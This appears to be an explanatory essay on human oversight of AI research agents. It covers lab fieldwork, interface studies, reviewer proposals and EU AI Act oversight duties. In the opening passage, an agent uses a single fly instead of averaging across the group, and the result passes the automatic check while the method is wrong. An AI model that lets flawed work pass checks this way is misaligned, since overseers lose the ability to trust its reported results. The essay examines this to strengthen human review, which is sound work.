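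One example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

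Suppose three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, an average of 10. An agent that measures only the second fly would also report 10, but it would be right by luck and could be badly wrong about the next group.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher used a simple graph to check that the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But one programming language numbers the first video frame 0 and another numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame, and the graph still looks plausible.

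The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. The agent has to guess if they give too little detail, but if they give too much, the scientist has already done most of the thinking and the test no longer shows whether the agent could have done it.

These cases show that a correct-looking result can hide a faulty method, but not how often this happens. They also give some evidence for human review, because people in the laboratory caught the fault in the fly averages. Those people were experts who had the agent's records and whose job was to inspect runs, whereas an official with an hour before a meeting has none of these advantages.

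Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, to explain the controls better and to show selected information instead of everything. A full record can be long. In one test of five cooperating agents, a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents produced 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also want organisations that use agents to give reviewers enough time, training and authority, and to ensure access to logs and independent review after a failure.

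The Microsoft study partly tests the first proposal, since its new interface linked each requirement to the agent's steps. People using it found errors faster but didn't find more of them. This suggests that better displays alone will not solve the problem, which is consistent with Passi and Singh's view that visibility is only one of several conditions. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic tested whether more training, time or authority helps reviewers catch more errors, so there is less direct evidence for the organisational half of the proposal.

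### What only the user can decide

The strongest reason to keep people involved is that some questions depend on the user's preferences, so a checking program can't settle them unless someone supplies those preferences. In one task, an aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave local residents a discount. Participants who noticed the varying prices disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, a participant received five of six suitable recipes and considered that enough. Several participants changed what they wanted after seeing the first results.

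The official may also know things that no published study mentions, for example that the committee rejected a scheme last year because of a bus route. The committee can also question the official and hold them to account for the advice, which it can't do with an agent. The argument from accountability doesn't depend on how many errors people catch, although an official who signs a brief without being able to check it is the crumple zone that Passi and Singh describe.

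Data on real use fit this view fairly well. Users rejected far more plans than commands, and they interrupted most often to supply context or corrections. Neither finding shows that the final work improved, and a user's judgement does not always help. For example, an official who prefers agreeable answers may steer the agent away from the boundary-road result.

The two positions therefore partly agree. Passi and Singh accept that users are necessary to oversight but object to relying on them alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also expect human review to remain important as models improve, because people's standards are personal and change during the work.

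The measurements suggest asking people fewer, more specific questions. Software can block forbidden actions and compare every claim with its source, while the official decides the scope of the brief, the trade-offs and whether to send it. The official could see the question "The 35% fall applies only inside the zones. Should the headline cover the main roads as well?" instead of "Approve this brief?", and could answer it in seconds. But the system can show that question only if a checker has already noticed the missing words, so someone who knows the subject still needs to audit a sample of briefs against the papers.

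### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that supervisors can understand its abilities and limits and watch for anomalies. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article sets a number of supervisors only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

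A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. This formally covers much of what Passi and Singh ask for, but awareness of a bias may not be enough to overcome it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An example of such a cause would be fifty approval requests in one session.

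Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from their interaction with people. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This would clearly apply to a recruitment tool that ranks certain applicants low, collects few clicks on them and then retrains on those clicks. It is less clear whether a system with fixed weights "continues to learn" if it only stores notes.

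Both articles apply to two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first group is AI that serves as a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, where certain EU product safety rules apply and require an outside assessment. The second is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement and the courts. A system in the second group can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

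Classification depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose, not on how the system works. So a search agent sold to judges for researching facts and law can be high-risk, while a general research agent with the same model and tools usually isn't. The official's English council is outside the EU, but even a council in Lyon using the agent for a traffic policy brief would normally fall outside both articles. An organisation that turned the general agent into a tool for screening job applicants could take on the provider's duties itself.

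The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system in a product no longer counts as one if its provider intends it solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026.

They also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 15. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

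A weaker duty also covers agents outside the high-risk class. The AI Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Under the amendments, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The council in Lyon would have to take steps to help its staff understand the research agent, but these rules would not require it to give anyone the time or authority to check the agent's briefs.
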